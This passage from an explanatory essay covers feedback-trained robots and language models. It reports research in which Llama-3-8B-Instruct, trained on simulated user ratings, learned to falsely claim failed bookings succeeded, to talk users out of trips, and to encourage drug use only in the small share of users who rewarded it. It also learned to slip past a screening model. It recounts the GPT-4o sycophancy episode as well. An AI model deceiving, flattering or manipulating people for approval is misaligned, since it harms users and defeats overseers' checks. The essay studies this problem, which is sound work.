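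Software that recognises "oops" in English won't automatically recognise its equivalents in other languages. Tone might carry over better, since Fernald found similar approving tones in four languages. But all four are European, and the Cardiff experiments with Greek words did not test how Greek speakers sound when they do something by accident. Cui and colleagues warn that a program trained on faces may work less well for people its training data represents poorly, and the same risk applies to voices.

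### Learning to please

When a person demonstrating a task says "Woops!", they are reacting to their own action, and the robot has no influence over that reaction. But a robot that learns from people's reactions to its own behaviour can influence those reactions. If training rewards pleased reactions, anything that pleases the person counts as success, including hiding a failure.

A robot that learned to avoid angry faces might handle cups carefully only when someone is in the room, much as the 18-month-olds were deterred only while the angry woman could see them.

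Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this problem in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those that received a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

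In one setting, the user wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the tool and tended to give poor feedback when the model admitted the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong. Harmful behaviour like this appeared within a few rounds of training in all four settings the researchers tried.

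In another setting, users talked to the model about problems such as drug use. The researchers varied what share of users would reward the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to recognise those users from the description that came with each conversation, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Averages over all users would hardly show this, and the models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

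The researchers also used a second model to screen the training conversations for harmful ones. They either discarded these or trained the first model against them, much as a robot could give a marked accident zero weight or a penalty. Screening often reduced the harm, but neither option was consistently better. In the booking task, screening stopped the first model's false claims about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. The screening model missed some of the subtler behaviour, which training continued to reward.

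These users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiments show what training can do with such users, but not how common such users are. The booking result depends less on how the users were designed, because no real customer could see the error either. The viewers of the taxi game, by contrast, could see the whole grid, so the taxi could hardly please them except by scoring. A robot that tidies a room while its owner is out is closer to the booking model.

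Something similar happened with ChatGPT, a widely used product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later.

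The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping the flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Users also gave these ratings deliberately, whereas a learner that used facial expressions and tones of voice would get many more reactions, most of them given without thought.

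OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the company released it. These trials use measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so the company was partly testing the model on the same signal it had trained the model to increase. A model that had learned to please people would do well on that test whether or not its advice was good.

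In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later discover the truth, as a traveller would on reaching the airport without a ticket. It will help less with flattery that people go on enjoying. The airline's records would show whether the booking exists, however the customer feels about it. There was no such record for Nico's wave, because the only measure of a good wave was whether the tutor liked it.
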